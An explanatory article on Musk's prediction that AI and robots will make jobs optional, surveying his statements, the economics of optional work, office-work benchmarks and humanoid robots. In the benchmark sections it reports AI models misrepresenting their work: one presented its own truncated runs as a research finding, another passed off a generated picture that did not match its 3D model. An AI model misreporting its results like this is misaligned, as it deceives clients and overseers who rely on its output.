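# Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will make jobs optional

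## What Musk said and what the claim means

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, has predicted since 2023 that artificial intelligence (AI) and robots will take over most or all of the work people now do, that everyone will have a high income anyway, and that holding a job will therefore be optional. The forecast combines a technical prediction about what machines will be able to do with an economic one about who will get what they produce, and a person can accept either without the other. Newspapers reported the prediction again in October 2026.

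Musk stands to gain financially if his prediction comes true. Tesla makes electric cars and is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot with roughly human shape and reach that can work in places built for people. At Tesla's annual meeting on 3 December 2026, he estimated that humanoid robots could in the long run bring in about 80% of the company's revenue, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). His Tesla pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, includes a goal of delivering a million of them, as Fore (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says money might ‘not even matter’ in the future*. SpaceX launches rockets, runs the Starlink satellite network and now also works on AI and computing. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, told the same meeting that talks between the two companies were progressing but had produced no agreement, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder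 meeting* (2026). Musk's stake doesn't make the forecast wrong, but the world full of humanoid robots he describes would also be a market for his own product.

### The October reports

On 30 October 2026 the Hindi newspaper Deshbandhu stated in the headline of *एलन मस्क का बड़ा दावा* (2026) that AI and robots would do all of people's work and that a job would become just an option. It credited the idea to a discussion Musk had "recently" had at the All-In Summit, the yearly conference of an American podcast about technology and investing. Musk appeared there on 14 September 2026, more than six weeks earlier, so even by the newspaper's account he did not make the remark in October.

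It is doubtful that Musk made the prediction in September either. *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a summary of the All-In video that a forum user posted the same day, covers the history of SpaceX, computers in orbit, a planned chip plant, the Starship rocket and Musk's proposal that AI companies test one another's models for safety. It does not mention optional jobs. Musk may have made the prediction in passing and the summary left it out, but it was evidently not what the session was about.

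The October headline repeats, almost word for word, a remark Musk made two and a half years earlier that is much easier to trace. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, he told a conference in Paris by video link that in the long term "any job that somebody does will be optional". People who wanted a job could have one "kinda like a hobby", he said, and AI and robots would supply whatever goods and services anyone wanted.

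The October reports most likely present Musk's old remarks under a new date. However, he could have repeated the line at the Golden Age of American Innovation Summit in Washington on 8 October. *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'* (Welch, 2026) includes a photograph of him there.

### The statements in order

The idea goes back at least to Musk's conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in London on 2 November 2023, at the end of Britain's AI Safety Summit. Musk told Sunak that eventually nobody would need a job, though people could still have one for personal satisfaction. He also predicted an "age of abundance" with "universal high income" instead of universal basic income, according to Hilotin's *Elon Musk* (2026).

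At the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington in November 2025, Musk said "My prediction is that work will be optional" and compared having a job to growing vegetables, the comparison newspapers have quoted most. Anyone can buy vegetables at the store, and growing them is harder, but some people grow them because they enjoy it. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected work to become optional within 10 to 20 years. In January 2026 he went further and spoke of a universal "you can have whatever you want" income, in an interview that Fortune (2026) covered in a story about saving for retirement.

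On 2 July 2026, Musk wrote "Work will be optional" on X, the social network he controls. Later that month, the Austrian newspaper Heute wrote in *Elon Musk* (2026) that machines would take nearly all jobs and work would become optional.

By the autumn he had shifted his emphasis from jobs to income. In an interview with the Chinese state broadcaster China Media Group, released on 26 September, he said, "My prediction is that there will be effectively universal high income." He doubted that money would matter. He said robots would look after children, teach, and care for elderly parents, and Fore quotes him as saying that "if you want a castle, robots will build you a castle".

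Three days later, on 29 September, Musk spoke to reporters outside the West Wing of the White House, with President Donald Trump beside him, after a lunch for technology executives. *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the exchange. Musk said the most likely outcome was an age of abundance, again with a universal high income, and that robots and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would give everyone in the world "better medical care than anyone here, including me". A reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs had always changed and compared the present with the time when "computer" was a human occupation. He ended with "I think we'll see an evolution of roles", in the fuller wording that the Substack user Sri (2026) posted the next day.

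That answer is in tension with the July X post. People whose roles evolve move into new jobs and still live on their wages, but they would not need those jobs if work were optional. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, took Musk to mean that jobs would evolve rather than disappear. Hilotin suggests a way to reconcile the two, reading the White House remarks as a description of the transition to abundance, during which demand for human labour could stay strong. Musk may well have meant this, but he did not say so to the reporter, who had asked about the people who lose their jobs during that transition.

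The October statement that was recorded is Musk's conversation with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, on Isaacson's new podcast *The Builders*. Sources differ on its date because the news site Axios published a preview on the night of 16 to 17 October and the episode came out on Tuesday, 20 October. Stan (2026), in *Musk tells Isaacson only AI and robots can fix US debt*, follows the preview, while the Chinese site 虎嗅网, in *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), follows the broadcast. According to those two accounts, the conversation was mainly about the American national debt, which Musk thinks only AI and robots can solve, about how much robots could add to world output, and about whether people could keep control of machines far cleverer than themselves. It dealt more with the wealth that is supposed to make work optional than with optional work itself.

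At the Tesla meeting on 3 December, Musk said that superintelligence combined with humanoid robots was the only path to a good future he could foresee, and that it might bring universal high income, as 凤凰网 reported. In an interview that the podcaster Tim Pool released late on Sunday 6 December, he warned of "total societal collapse" and said that "the only solution to not going bankrupt is superintelligence robots". The tone is darker, and he presents abundance as something the United States needs to stay solvent. He had already made this argument to Isaacson in October, and Stan traces it back to December 2025. Musk did not change his forecast about jobs in the Pool interview.

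Musk used the word "optional" in 2024, in 2025 and in the July post, but his best-documented statements from autumn 2026 are about income, medical care and debt. He has not withdrawn the earlier claim, and the later statements are easiest to understand as his reasons for believing it.

### High income and basic income

Musk's phrase "universal high income" is a play on universal basic income (UBI), an old proposal to give everyone a regular, unconditional cash payment, usually large enough to cover basic needs such as food and housing. Musk is talking about much more than that, including castles and better doctors than a billionaire can now hire, although he doesn't name a sum in any of the remarks above.

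UBI is a policy, while universal high income, as Musk uses the term, is an outcome in which everyone lives far above subsistence without having to work. This difference is less obvious, but it matters more for judging the forecast. A government that adopts UBI has to decide how much to pay and which taxes to raise, and a critic can check the sums. Universal high income could come about through cash payments, free services, shares in the companies that own the robots, or prices so low that a small income buys a great deal. Hilotin's explanation relies on the last of these, with machines raising the supply of goods and services so much that the economy can give everyone a much higher standard of living. Someone can predict universal high income without saying what should be done to bring it about.

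### Optional for whom?

"Work will be optional" can mean that people no longer need wages or that employers no longer need people. Musk's comparisons with hobbies and gardens are plainly about workers, who could choose whether to work. Yet most of the evidence he offers is about employers. In the January interview, as quoted by Fortune, he said that AI could already do perhaps half or more of all jobs that involve "anything short of shaping atoms". That is a reason to think companies will be able to do without staff, but it doesn't show how people would support themselves without wages.

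Let *c* be what it costs a person to live well for a year, *w* what the best job open to that person pays, and *y* what the person receives without working, whether from savings, shares, a pension or the state. Work is optional for the person when *y* is at least as large as *c*. People are dispensable to employers when machines do the same work so cheaply that *w* falls far below *c*. The second condition can hold without the first, because a fall in *w* does not itself raise *y*.

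Suppose, with invented figures, that a robot can do an hour of warehouse work for $3. No employer who can get the robot will pay a person more than that for the same work, so a person working 2,000 hours a year earns at most $6,000. Suppose also that living well costs $40,000 a year, and that the warehouse worker owns no shares and receives no payments. Total output may be higher than before, and the owner of the robots can stop working. But the worker still needs a wage, while the company no longer needs the worker, and the job would not pay enough to live on.

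Cheaper goods alone would not make work optional. Say the robots also make everything so cheap that living well costs only $6,000 a year. The worker can now afford that, but only by working all 2,000 hours. As long as *y* is zero and *c* is above zero, a person has to work, however low prices are. The exception is if goods cost nothing, which may be why Musk so often moves from talking about abundance to claiming that money will stop mattering. Otherwise, work becomes optional only if somebody provides people with an income that does not come from their labour.

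Conversely, a pensioner with a good pension or the heir to a fortune doesn't need wages today, even though plenty of employers would still hire them. Work is already optional for these people in Musk's sense, but they can stop only because others keep working. People who still have jobs provide the pensioner's food, electricity and nursing care. For everyone to have the same freedom at the same time, machines must do whatever work nobody volunteers to do, which is why the forecast depends so heavily on robots.

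Musk's comparison to a vegetable garden leaves out the income people need to buy things. A person who gives up gardening can still buy vegetables at the store, but only with money, which for most people comes from a job. The reporter at the White House saw the same gap in Musk's promise of medical care for all, since a person without an income may not get treatment even if it is superb.

For paid work to be a "choice", people need enough income to live without it, and some employers must still want to hire people. If no employers do, someone who wants a job may not find one, leaving only unpaid activity, which Musk, speaking in Paris, called a "hobby".

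### The steps the forecast needs

Taken apart, Musk's prediction is a chain of five claims:

1. AI becomes able to do the mental part of nearly all jobs.
2. Robots become able to do the physical part, reliably and for less than it costs to employ people.
3. Output per person rises far above its present level.
4. The gains reach everyone, including people who own no part of the machines.
5. People can live well without employment.

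Musk himself expects mental work to be automated before physical work. At a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September 2026, he said that AI would soon do digital tasks at "Stockfish level", referring to a chess program that no human player can beat, and that more than a billion humanoid robots would follow. The source is again a viewer's summary, *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026), but in 虎嗅网's translated extracts from the Isaacson podcast, he makes much the same argument seven weeks later.

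In both accounts, Musk estimates that AI without bodies would add only about 20% to 30% to the world economy, or some $30 trillion in the Isaacson version. The world economy has recently grown roughly 3% a year, and at that rate it would expand by the same amount in six to nine years without superintelligence. On Musk's own figures, then, AI without robots would not come close to freeing everyone from work or providing universal high income. He expects the explosive growth to come from machines that move physical things, with each robot producing about five times as much as a person.

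Enormous output would take more than working robots. Hilotin writes that the vision depends, among other things, on huge increases in automated manufacturing and on plentiful energy and computing capacity. Musk himself told the G20 meeting that AI data centres would be about 15 gigawatts short of power by 2027, because chip production was growing by 40% to 50% a year and the power supply outside China was not keeping up. People can build power stations, so such a shortage doesn't refute the prediction, but a single missing input can hold back everything else for years.

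The fourth step is about who receives the gains. That depends on ownership, taxes and politics, and better technology cannot settle it. The earlier steps depend on how capable AI becomes, how cheap robots get and how fast output grows. These are matters of engineering and economics, and evidence about them accumulates every year. Musk's formula covers the fourth step only with the word "universal". Puri (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare*, cautioned two days after the White House remarks that both the transition and a fair distribution of the benefits remained uncertain.

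American medicine, the example Musk chose, is a fair warning that a country can have no shortage of doctors, drugs or money by the world's standards while millions of its people have no claim on them. Stanciuc points out that health spending in the United States came to $14,775 a person in 2024, nearly double the average in similarly wealthy countries, and that about 26.7 million Americans had no health insurance for all of last year.

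The outcome also depends on which step fails. If AI can do desk work but robots remain clumsy, office workers lose bargaining power while cleaners, nurses and electricians remain in demand, and nearly everyone still needs a wage. If the robots work but energy or some other input runs short, machines may replace many people without making society much richer. If output soars but the owners of the machines keep the gains, employers no longer need workers who still depend on wages. The White House reporter was worried about this last outcome, which could happen even if Musk is right about the technology.

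Even if every step in the prediction came true, people could end up comfortable but miserable. In the January interview, Musk himself warned that a high universal income might come with social unrest and a deeper crisis of meaning. He asked whether people really want a future in which they get everything they want, "because it means that your job won't matter".

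## How much desk work AI can do

Musk expects jobs done at a computer to disappear first. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he predicted that AI would take over these jobs "like lightning", while skilled trades might remain in demand longer, according to IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Will Take Over Desk Jobs 'Like Lightning' in Resurfaced Clip* (2026).

It makes sense for AI to take on desk work before physical work. Desk work consists largely of text, numbers and images, which a computer can handle without a body, and a company can give a better model to millions of users overnight, whereas someone has to build every robot. AI's progress so far is harder to judge. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. The same month, the research group Epoch AI found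 that no model could do any of its test tasks to the standard it sets for its own staff. The results differ largely because a computer can check a proof, while a person has to judge the quality of most office work.

### Tasks and jobs

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it act as well as write. Suppose a sales manager wants an agent to update the customer records from last month's emails. The model first breaks that goal into steps. It then chooses an action, such as searching the mailbox. The software carries out the action and sends back the result, which may be a list of emails, an error message or a picture of the screen. The model uses the result to choose its next action, and repeats this process until it concludes that the records are complete. A good agent then checks its work, for instance by reopening some of the records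 and comparing them with the emails.

AI agents can now do a good deal of desk work. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI operates a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with a different set-up, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

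Long tasks are hard partly because mistakes add up. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects itself, it has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error. An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes does far better, so its ability to check its work matters as much as its skill at any one step.

Even an agent that finishes the task has done only part of the manager's job. The manager noticed that the records were out of date, decided they were worth fixing, knew which mailbox to look in, and will take the blame if a customer gets the wrong invoice. Office workers do this sort of thing all day, often without anyone having described it. They also sit in meetings, calm angry clients and switch tasks when something more urgent comes up.

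*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, as "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. Mollick, a business-school professor, adds that this description leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

One way to check whether a whole line of work has been automated, and not just some of its tasks, is to ask how far output would fall without the people. In every major sector of the economy it would still fall by 100%, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Six milestones for AI automation*. Without farm workers, for example, combine harvesters would sit idle. Cotra would count AI research as fully automated if a leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. An office where AI does nine tenths of the tasks could still produce nothing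 without people to do the rest, but it might need far fewer of them than before.

### Tests on real office work

Epoch AI has tested AI models on the organisation's own work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

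*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met on average 65% of the requirements Epoch would use to assess an employee's work. Epoch counts that as a failure because it would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the 65% doesn't show that AI is two thirds of the way to doing the job.

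The failures were more serious than typos. In a trial experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to work from but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer drew a clean and simple one.

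Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard AI tests. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. OpenAI had used the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch's results for Astra.

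Epoch's tasks are few and come from one unusual employer, so the percentages don't measure office work in general. The October rules were strict because they didn't give the AI the feedback and second try that a new employee would get from colleagues. But they also made the work easier, because someone at Epoch had already chosen the tasks and decided what a good result would look like.

A draft that meets 82% of the requirements can save a lot of time, but someone still has to find and fix the rest. Hong and colleagues therefore expect the economic effect to come in jumps, as AI reaches the full standard on one task after another and people hand those tasks over to it. This has already happened at Epoch with a simple chart-making task. The researchers dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work.

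### Freelance projects and expert comparisons

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, or about 25 hours each. Human judges compare an AI agent's work on each project with what a paid professional produced from the same brief and files. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good.

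When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By summer 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5's score at 16.1%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best available agent would probably do better today.

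The organisers equipped these agents well, with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would, until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 a project, while the average client had paid roughly $600. At a success rate of 15.8%, a client who spent the full $150 every time would pay about $950 for each acceptable result and would have to recognise the bad ones. Freelancers are protected at present mainly because the agents' work usually isn't good enough. Cost is unlikely to protect them for long, because most projects cost less than the limit and AI prices tend to fall.

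Some of the AI's work is also deceptive. One client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, misshapen 3D model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show that model. Only someone who opened the model in the right program would have seen the difference.

AI looks more capable on GDPval, a test OpenAI built in 2025 from tasks in 44 occupations. Experienced members of each occupation compare a document, spreadsheet or presentation made by AI with one made by another professional, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test, the best model equalled or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 did so in about 71% in December 2025. OpenAI did not report a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted, which makes the test less useful for judging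 current models.

The two tests' results differ so much mainly because the tests involve different work. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to use design, video or sound software, while GDPval consists largely of the writing and tables that language models handle best. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed both tests and a third, APEX-Agents, and concluded that even high scores would not show that AI could take over an entire digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. The freelance projects come closest to whole jobs, since the client wants only the finished product, and AI still failed at them about five times out of six.

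### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR runs each model about eight times on every task and pays people to do the tasks too. It then fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

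*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* ln *t*)))

Here *a* reflects how capable the model is, and *b* reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, which equals exp(*a*/*b*).

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra now has a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a person about a working week. This task length, called the horizon, has been doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, so a model in late 2027 would have an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person ten weeks. Most jobs require a success rate above 50%, but the horizon for more reliable work should also lengthen if success rates keep rising across task lengths.

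Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Timing how long a person takes to do a month's work requires someone to spend a month doing it.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined the method with data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Fithian found that among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. Some of the early progress was therefore less impressive than it looked, but the recent progress has come on longer tasks, where extra length does make the work harder.

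The bigger problem for Musk's forecast is that METR tests only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) emphasises, and does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. The Center for AI Safety tried the same analysis on its freelance projects, but it did not work because the agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they could not reliably transcribe music or test a video game by playing it, which a skilled person does quickly. A steadily rising time horizon in programming is good evidence about programming, but it does not show when AI will be able to do an architect's or an office manager's work.

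### Anthropic's own work and the mathematical proofs

The strongest evidence for Musk's prediction comes from the companies that make AI. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

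Programming is a large and well-paid kind of desk work, and programmers at Anthropic now write little of the code themselves. Increasingly, they tell Claude what to build and review what it has written. The company still needs engineers for this work, so the first figure is compatible with AI doing nearly all of one task without eliminating the job.

The 26% figure goes further, because leading a piece of research includes deciding what to do next. But Anthropic based it on ratings from its own models, and such ratings can be far too high. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. It still passed far too many projects by newer models. For GPT-5.5, it passed 17.9%, while people accepted 6.3%. Even if Anthropic's estimate were three times too high, the share of research Claude led would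 have risen from almost none to nearly 9% in half a year.

An independent test from October is less encouraging. Epoch asked AI agents to invent a method of training AI that would match one from a recent research paper the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best result achieved 15% of the improvement the human researchers had found. Owen and Bye warn in the article's subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

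In mathematics, a computer can check an AI's proof, so nobody has to rely on the AI's rating of its own work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came via Claude (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step of an argument. Days later, Anthropic published a Lean version of a proof that VP ≠ VNP and credited it to a Claude model (Linford, 2026, *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*). VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that concerns which quantities a computer can work out with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. In *VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

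These proofs make it hard to argue that office work is too intellectually demanding for AI, since almost none of it is as difficult as the Riemann hypothesis. But an agent doing office work has no equivalent of Lean, the proof-checking software, to check whether its marketing plan is right.

### Work that a computer can check

Automatic checking helps AI both in training and in use. During training, a developer can have a model attempt millions of programming or mathematical problems and strengthen whatever led to correct answers, without paying anyone to mark them. In use, the model can keep trying until an answer passes the check.

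Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and a reliable check lets the agent identify a correct solution. Without a check, about five of the 100 attempts will be correct on average, but the agent won't know which, and picking one at random gives it only a 5% chance of being right. A person could read all 100, but that would create work rather than save it.

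AI models are still poor substitutes for that person. The Center for AI Safety found that its agents overrated their own output, and in Epoch's November test the models preferred their own work to better work by people. An AI judge of freelance projects would have to open the 3D model and inspect it as a client would, which takes the same skills the AI worker lacks. This explains how GPT-5.5's bathroom picture could fool an automatic judge. It also fits Epoch's results, in which the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that call for judgment.

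AI can still fail when its results can be checked. A computer can tell instantly whether a player has won *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win more than 90% of games at the basic level, but at the hardest level the best model wins 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. The agents in Epoch's research test could also measure their progress, but each measurement required an expensive experiment, so they could not try thousands of ideas.

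Most office jobs mix work that a computer can check with work that it can't. A program can check whether a bookkeeper's accounts match the bank statement. It can't check whether the bookkeeper should query a strange invoice from an important client, or how to phrase the email, because that depends on what the client is like and what happened last year. A manager who hires someone may not know for a year whether it was a good choice, and will never find out how the other candidates would have done. No test can settle in advance whether a report answers the question the boss had in mind.

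Companies can turn some of this into work that AI can learn from. Epoch wrote down what it expects of a good chart or research plan, and an AI developer can pay experts in law, accounting or design to write similar standards and mark thousands of attempts. This is slower and more expensive than running a proof through Lean, and the experts will disagree. But AI can improve quickly without a perfect check, as its rise from 2.5% to 15.8% on freelance projects shows. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, expects AI to change many of the jobs exposed to it rather than eliminate them, according to IBTimes UK. This fits what AI can do in late 2026. For Musk's prediction to come true, AI would also have to do the parts of those jobs that still need people.

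## Whether humanoid robots can do the physical work

Musk expects most of the abundance he promises to come from machines that cook, carry, clean and build, so his forecast depends more on robots than on office software. Companies installed about 542,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024 and bought about 199,000 service robots, mainly for transport, reception and cleaning, according to Yicai's *2025年全球售出约7000台人形机器人* (2026). But a welding arm can only weld, and only where engineers bolted it down. A humanoid robot is supposed to do thousands of different jobs in existing kitchens, warehouses and hospitals, with the tools people already use.

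### From camera image to movement

A humanoid robot told to put a mug in the dishwasher uses cameras in its head, and often in its wrists, to photograph the kitchen many times a second. Sensors in its joints measure the angle of each elbow, knee and finger, and a motion sensor like the one in a phone detects whether its body is tilting. Some robots also have fingertip pads that measure pressure.

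A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, the robot's joint angles and the words of an instruction. It works much like a language model but outputs movements instead of text, usually as a list of positions for each joint over the next second or so. A simpler, faster program turns that list into electric currents for the motors, hundreds of times a second, and corrects for slips and bumps so that the robot stays upright. The model then uses new camera images to produce the next list.

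A large model is too slow to control a robot's fingers directly, so some companies pair it with a smaller, faster one. In Helix, which the Californian company Figure introduced in 2025, the large model interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and the small one sets the movements 200 times a second. The robot has to carry the chips that run both models, because it could drop an object while waiting for a response from a distant data centre. Tesla plans to put its new AI5 chip in Optimus around April 2027.

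An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so most joints also need gears that trade speed for force. The hand is the most crowded part of the robot. A human hand can make more than 20 independent movements, and a finger has hardly any room for a motor, so designers often put the motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables that work much like tendons.

### Learning from people and from simulation

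Chatbots learned from trillions of words that people had already written. Nobody had recorded how hard a hand pulls to free a plate from a rack, so robot companies have to produce most of their own data. Typically, a person wearing a headset and gloves steers the robot through a task while a computer stores the camera images and the joint movements. The developer then trains the model to reproduce what the person did. In the simplest version, training makes the average of

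|*a* − *f*(*o*, *l*)|²

as small as possible. Here *o* is what the sensors recorded at one moment, *l* is the instruction, *a* is the movement the person made and *f*(*o*, *l*) is the movement the model proposes.

This simple version averages the demonstrators' movements, which can cause it to fail. If half of them reached around the left side of a bottle and half around the right, the average movement goes straight into the bottle. Newer models learn the range of good movements and produce one of them rather than an average.

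Copying also becomes less reliable as a task goes on. A small error moves the hand to a position that wasn't in any demonstration. Because the model has no example to follow from there, its next error is likely to be larger. Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that if a copied skill goes wrong with probability ε at each step, the total error over *T* steps can grow in proportion to ε*T*², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the error. Developers reduce the problem by having a person take over when the robot makes a mistake and adding the correction to the training data.

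Simulation gives robots practice that people could not provide. Thousands of simulated robots can fall over at once without breaking anything, and the training reinforces whatever movements kept them upright. Developers randomly vary the friction, weights and motor strength so that the skill still works in a real robot. This is very effective for walking, running and dancing, because a computer can calculate quite accurately how stiff legs behave on a hard floor. A wet towel or a strawberry under a fingertip is much harder to simulate, so a robot that can do a somersault may be unable to button a shirt.

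Tesla is particularly short of data for training robots. Its cars record driving wherever customers take them, but it has no comparable fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them and have them practise in what it calls an Optimus Academy, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). If 20,000 robots each practised for ten hours a day, they would produce 200,000 hours of experience daily. By comparison, the company Physical Intelligence trained π0, one of the best-known robot models of 2024, on about 10,000 hours in total.

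The Academy is probably the best reason to expect fast progress, since language models improved enormously with more data. However, much of the Academy's data would come from failed attempts, and for some physical tasks, telling failures from successes is as hard as it is for office work. It is easier to check with a camera whether a robot has stacked a box than whether it has left a bathroom clean.

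### Hands, wear and unfamiliar rooms

On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, Musk said the company still had to fix the robot's AI, electromechanical design and reliability. He wanted to be sure the robot would not wear out after a month of use. An Optimus engineer on the call said the hand was among the hardest parts and the custom gears were not yet reliable enough. Musk said the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but also survive constant rubbing, and that a robot's skin, unlike a person's, does not heal.

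How reliable a robot needs to be depends on where it works. Suppose a factory robot places one part a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift, and succeeds 99% of the time. It fails about five times a shift. If a worker needs five minutes to fix each failure, one person can tend about 20 robots, and the factory still saves a good deal of labour. In a private home, no worker is on hand to fix mistakes, and a 1% chance of dropping a glass or leaving the stove on is far too high.

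Every home is also different. Musk said in October that many impressive demonstrations by humanoid robots were scripted routines that would not work in the real world. Some evidence suggests that models can handle places that were not in their training data. In 2025, Physical Intelligence sent a wheeled robot with two arms into unfamiliar homes to tidy kitchens and bedrooms. After training in about 100 other places, its π0.5 model did nearly as well as a version trained in the test home. This suggests that varied training data can solve much of the problem, although the test did not cover harder jobs such as installing a sink.

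Running time is a smaller obstacle. The Optimus prototype that Tesla showed in 2022 had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery and used about 500 watts when walking briskly, so it could walk for roughly four and a half hours. Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker that Hyundai controls, says its Atlas robot runs for about four hours and can change its own battery in a few minutes. Battery changes are easy to arrange in a factory but would be less convenient on a building site or in a disaster area.

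### Optimus at the end of 2026

Tesla is building the third version of Optimus in Fremont, California, where it used to make its Model S and Model X cars. In its second-quarter update for 2026, Tesla wrote that it had begun building the line and expected production later in the year. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises an investigation in which the technology news site The Information reported that the factory built several hundred robots a week in August, up from a few dozen in the spring. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

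Few of these robots do useful work. Tesla keeps most of them for testing, training and collecting data. Those in its factories do specific tasks that engineers programmed in advance, under supervision and in tightly controlled areas. The Information also found that the robots' hands were breaking, that parts on the assembly line did not fit properly and that suppliers could not maintain quality at volume. Tesla does not intend to sell the third version in its current form, and the commercial model must first pass stricter durability tests.

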